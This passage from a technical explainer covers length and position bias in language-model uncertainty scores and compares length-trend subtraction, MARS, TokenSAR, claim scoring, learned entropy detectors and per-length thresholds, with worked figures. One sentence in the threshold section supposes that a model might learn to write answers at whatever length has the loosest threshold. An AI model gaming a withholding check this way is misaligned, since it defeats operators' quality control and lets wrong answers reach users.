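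For translation, the correction raised the best PRR in 60 of the 72 combinations of model, test set and quality metric, and lowered it in eight. Five of the eight were on Finnish–English, where XCOMET rated longer translations higher for all three models. The lower entropy of long translations was therefore partly justified, and the correction removed it. This explanation doesn't fit the 2019 Russian–English set, where XCOMET quality also rose with length but the PRR of Llama's mean token entropy improved from 0.32 to 0.51.

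An operator therefore needs some labels to find out whether the label-free version is safe to use. A few hundred may be enough. Vashurin and colleagues fitted the quality trend to 500 outputs spread evenly across the range of lengths. With Llama on arithmetic, this raised the PRR of mean token entropy from 0.34 to 0.39, compared with 0.40 with all the labels.

### Curved trends and unfamiliar lengths

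The method assumes a linear trend. To test this, Vashurin and colleagues also fitted quadratic and cubic curves to Llama's translation scores and found no consistent improvement. In their COMET results, the quadratic curve matched or beat the line on all eight test sets for the summed score (for example, 0.47 against 0.41 on the 2019 Russian–English set), but was worse on all eight for mean token entropy. The cubic curve did about as well as the line for mean token entropy. A curve that follows the average trend more closely does not necessarily rank outputs better, perhaps because it bends too far at lengths with few examples.

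Some of the trend can survive the correction. In one example with German–English translations, the slope of the summed score went from 0.45 to zero, but the slope of the averaged score went only from −0.14 to −0.06, and that of mean token entropy from −0.18 to −0.07.

A straight line fits poorly when entropy falls quickly at first and then levels off. The falling profile used earlier, in which token entropy drops from 1.2 nats towards 0.2, gives means of 0.87, 0.45 and 0.30 nats for answers of 5, 20 and 50 tokens. The least-squares line for these three points is $0.83 - 0.0116L$. Subtracting it leaves 0.10, −0.15 and 0.05, so the 20-token answer looks the most reliable, even though all three answers have the same entropy at each position.

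The error grows outside the fitted range. For a 100-token answer, the line predicts −0.33 nats, which is impossible for an entropy. The actual mean is 0.25, so the corrected score is 0.58, far higher than the scores of the other three answers. An operator who fitted the line to short answers would needlessly withhold very long ones. For this profile, a line fitted to $1/L$ instead of $L$ would be almost exact beyond about 20 tokens, but a real model's profile may have a different shape.

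*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a length correction for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. When the correction was applied to data unlike the data it was fitted on, the rank correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one model, so the correction increased the bias. A length correction for uncertainty scores could fail in the same way if it is fitted on one mix of outputs and applied to another.

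Subtracting the length trend does little to correct position bias. Entropy tends to fall over the course of an output, and the subtraction can offset the average effect of this on mean entropy. But two outputs with the same length and score get the same correction, whether the uncertain token is a harmless opening word or a drug dose.

When the answer must come from a fixed list of labels, a system can correct each label separately. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models treat labels of different token lengths inconsistently even after length normalisation. Calibrating the score of each whole label raised F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by up to 10%. This method does not carry over directly to free text, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

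### Giving important tokens more weight

Meaning-Aware Response Scoring, or MARS, is the method that Bakman and colleagues introduced with the Red Planet example. It replaces the equal weights in the averaged score with

$$w_l = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{r_l}{2}$$

where $r_l$ is the importance of token $l$ and the importances add up to 1. The uncertainty score is then $-\sum_l w_l \ln p_l$.

Bakman and colleagues measured importance by removing one phrase at a time from the answer. A small model trained to compare answers then scored how well the shortened answer still matched the full one. The more a removal lowered the match, the more important the phrase, and its tokens shared that importance equally. To save time, they trained a 110-million-parameter model to find the phrases and their importances in one pass. This adds about 1.5% to the computation needed to run a 7-billion-parameter model.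 MARS needs token probabilities and this extra model, but no correctness labels for the operator's own task.

Suppose again that the model gives "Mars" a probability of 0.5 and is certain of every other word. If "Mars" gets all the importance, the MARS scores are 0.69 for the single word, 0.42 for "Mars is the Red Planet" and 0.40 for "Mars is known as the Red Planet". The averaged scores were 0.69, 0.14 and 0.10. "Mars" keeps at least half the weight however long the sentence becomes, so the MARS score never falls below about 0.35.

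Bakman and colleagues tested MARS with five models on three sets of factual questions. MARS raised the AUROC of the averaged score by 2.8 points on average, for example from 0.702 to 0.751 for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy gained at most 1.5 points with the same weighting. On 415 medical questions, whose answers often need several sentences of explanation, the averaged score improved only from 0.624 to 0.629.

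How MARS weights phrases may explain part of that small gain. A sharpening step exaggerates the differences between phrases, so if removing one phrase lowers the match by 0.05 more than removing another, the first gets about 150 times as much weight. This suits a question with a one-phrase answer. But if a reply names a medicine, a dose and a frequency, two of the three could have almost no effect on the score. The weights always add up to 1, so MARS is still an average and does not rise with the number of uncertain facts.

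MARS can reduce the weight of a harmless opening word, but within a name it still spreads weight over predictable later tokens. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, giving a phrase's whole weight to its most uncertain token barely changed the AUROC of the averaged score (0.751). Giving it all to the least uncertain token lowered the AUROC to 0.699, which fits the earlier finding that the later tokens of a name carry little information about error.

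The later comparison by Vashurin and colleagues includes TokenSAR, a similar score that weights each token by how much removing it changes the meaning of the output. With Llama on arithmetic, TokenSAR had the same slope against length (−0.109) and the same PRR (0.30) as the plain averaged score. The two scores were also nearly identical on summaries. On translations by EuroLLM, TokenSAR had a lower PRR than the plain average on seven of eight test sets when COMET measured quality. In a long output, removing one token may change the meaning so little that the weights end up almost equal. MARS might do better because it removes whole phrases and increases the differences between their weights, but Bakman and colleagues tested it only on question answering.

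### Scoring claims instead of whole answers

Another option is to split a long answer into claims and score each one. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many ways of doing this. They asked five models for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 scientific and geographical topics. A language model split each answer into an average of about 25 claims.

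One of the simplest methods worked best or nearly best throughout. It samples ten more answers to the same prompt, uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each one supports a given claim, and averages these probabilities to get the claim's confidence. The method needs no token probabilities or labels, but a 25-claim answer requires ten extra generations and about 250 comparisons. Using more than five samples improved results only slightly.

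The best claim scores had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and question set, compared with 0.57 to 0.72 for the best sentence scores. Sentences are harder to judge because they often contain several claims, some right and some wrong. The method of Farquhar and colleagues, which turns each claim into a question, works poorly on very small claims. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", and "comedian" is an equally correct answer. Question-based scores reached AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.65 on these claims.

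Splitting the answer into claims removes most of the dilution from connecting phrases, which no longer count. It also avoids most position effects in the original answer, because each new sample starts from the prompt. Claims the answer leaves out still get no score.

Claim scores also let the system abstain on part of an answer. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

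A system that accepts or withholds whole answers still has to combine the claim scores. Length matters again here because each extra claim is another chance of an error, as each extra word is in an utterance. Averaging the scores discards this effect of length, while multiplying the probabilities keeps it.

Bouchard and colleagues compared the average with the minimum, the geometric mean and an average weighted by rank. The plain average worked best overall, and using the minimum instead lowered the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But they defined an answer's accuracy as its share of correct claims, which favours averages, as word error rate did in the speech tests. They note that the minimum may still be better in high-risk uses, where a single unsupported claim matters more than the average.

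On the biographies, averaged claim confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.56 to 0.73. The length-normalised probability of the whole answer correlated at 0.03 for both Gemini models, 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o. On the scientific and geographical topics, the best correlations were lower, at 0.37 to 0.62 depending on the model.

### Learning which entropy features matter

A trained detector can combine an average, which dilutes spikes, with a maximum, which preserves them. The detector in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* uses the 15 most likely candidates for each token. If $p_{k,j}$ is the probability of the candidate ranked $k$ at position $j$, its contribution to the entropy, in bits, is

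$$s_{k,j} = -p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}$$

For each rank, the detector takes the mean and the maximum of these contributions over the answer:

$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{15}\left(\beta_k\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{k,j} + \gamma_k \max_j s_{k,j}\right)$$

A logistic regression learns the 31 weights from answers labelled right or wrong.

The detector had AUROCs of 0.820 to 0.858 with four models when trained and tested on separate questions from TriviaQA, compared with 0.746 to 0.814 for mean token entropy. Without retraining, it kept some of this advantage on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, with gains ranging from 1.4 points for Phi-4 to 7.2 for Ministral 8B. The detector needs hundreds to thousands of labelled answers. The 10 most likely candidates per token would probably be enough, since performance levelled off at about 8 to 10.

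The regression can balance the opposite length effects of the mean and the maximum, but only for the range of lengths in its training data, where the answers were short. Both effects are stronger in a 300-token answer, so the learned balance could be wrong there. The learned deferral rule in the FLAN-T5 cascades, which combines quantiles with the sum and average, depends on its training data in the same way.

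A detector can also learn length bias from its labels, as Santilli and colleagues' comparison of trained detectors suggests. Here a language model supplied the labels, and a large bias is less likely because people agreed with it on 95.7% of 1,333 answers. Position is still a problem because the detector has no feature for where a spike occurs, and the paper reports that false alarms about style or sentence structure were more common at the beginning of outputs.

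### A separate threshold for each length group

An operator can leave the score unchanged and set a separate threshold for each length group. In the earlier example, correct and wrong short answers scored 0.2 and 0.4, and correct and wrong long answers scored 0.6 and 0.8. Thresholds of 0.3 for short answers and 0.7 for long ones separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. This keeps what length indicates about correctness, because the operator sets each group's threshold from labelled answers in that group.

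The evidence for this approach comes from the science-question tests described earlier, which grouped questions by difficulty, so applying the approach to length is an inference.

Each group needs its own labelled answers. Showing with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is within a 10% limit requires at least 29 accepted answers if none is wrong, 46 if one is wrong, and 103 if five are wrong. A group with a true error rate of about 5% therefore needs roughly 100 accepted answers, and more labels than that because the system withholds some answers. A 2% limit requires 149 accepted answers even if none is wrong.

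These numbers are for one threshold in one group. If the operator has six groups and wants all six limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the simplest method is to divide the 5% chance of failure by six. The minimum for an error-free group then rises from 29 to 46 accepted answers. Wider groups need fewer labels overall and create fewer boundaries at which one extra token can change the decision, but they leave more length bias within each group.

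Another weakness of grouping by length is that a model update can move answers between groups by changing their length. Suppose the system shows 400 short answers, 20 of them wrong, and 400 long ones, 36 of them wrong. The error rates are 5% and 9%, both under a 10% limit. An update then makes the model answer easy questions more briefly, which moves 200 answers, two of them wrong, from the long group to the short one. If the system still shows all 800 answers, the short group has 22 errors in 600 (3.7%) and the long group has 34 in 200 (17%). The long group now exceeds the limit, although no answer has become less accurate and the total error rate is still 7%.

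When thresholds are set separately for each range of answer length, a model update can move answers into a different range. The abstention training that Gu and colleagues tested halved the average length of one model's responses to answerable questions. A model trained to avoid having its answers withheld might also learn to write answers of whatever length has the loosest threshold. Grouping by a property of the question, such as its subject or the form it came from, avoids both problems because an update cannot change a question's group. But subject and form may not correlate with length closely enough to remove the bias. An operator who groups by length should label a new sample and reset the thresholds after each update.

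Separate thresholds do nothing about position within an answer. An operator can combine them with a better score, since the corrections act at different stages:

| Correction | Labels and access needed | Length bias removed | Informative length lost | Position effects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract length trend | No labels; same access as the original score | Straight-line part of the trend | All of the straight-line part | Almost all |
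| Subtract length trend, restore quality trend | About 500 labelled outputs; same access | Part of the trend not matched by quality | Little, if both trends are straight and stable | Almost all |
| MARS | No labels for the task; token probabilities and a small extra model | Much of the dilution in short answers | Number of uncertain facts | Predictable later tokens in names; confidence after an early mistake |
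| Claim scoring | No labels; five to ten more samples and an entailment model | Dilution by connecting text | Number of claims, if averaged | Few, but omissions get no score |
| Learned entropy features | Hundreds to thousands of labelled answers; about 10 candidate probabilities per token | Part, within the lengths used in training | Depends on the training data | False alarms at the start |
| Threshold for each length group | Often 100 or more labelled answers per group; same access | Differences between groups | Little between groups | All |
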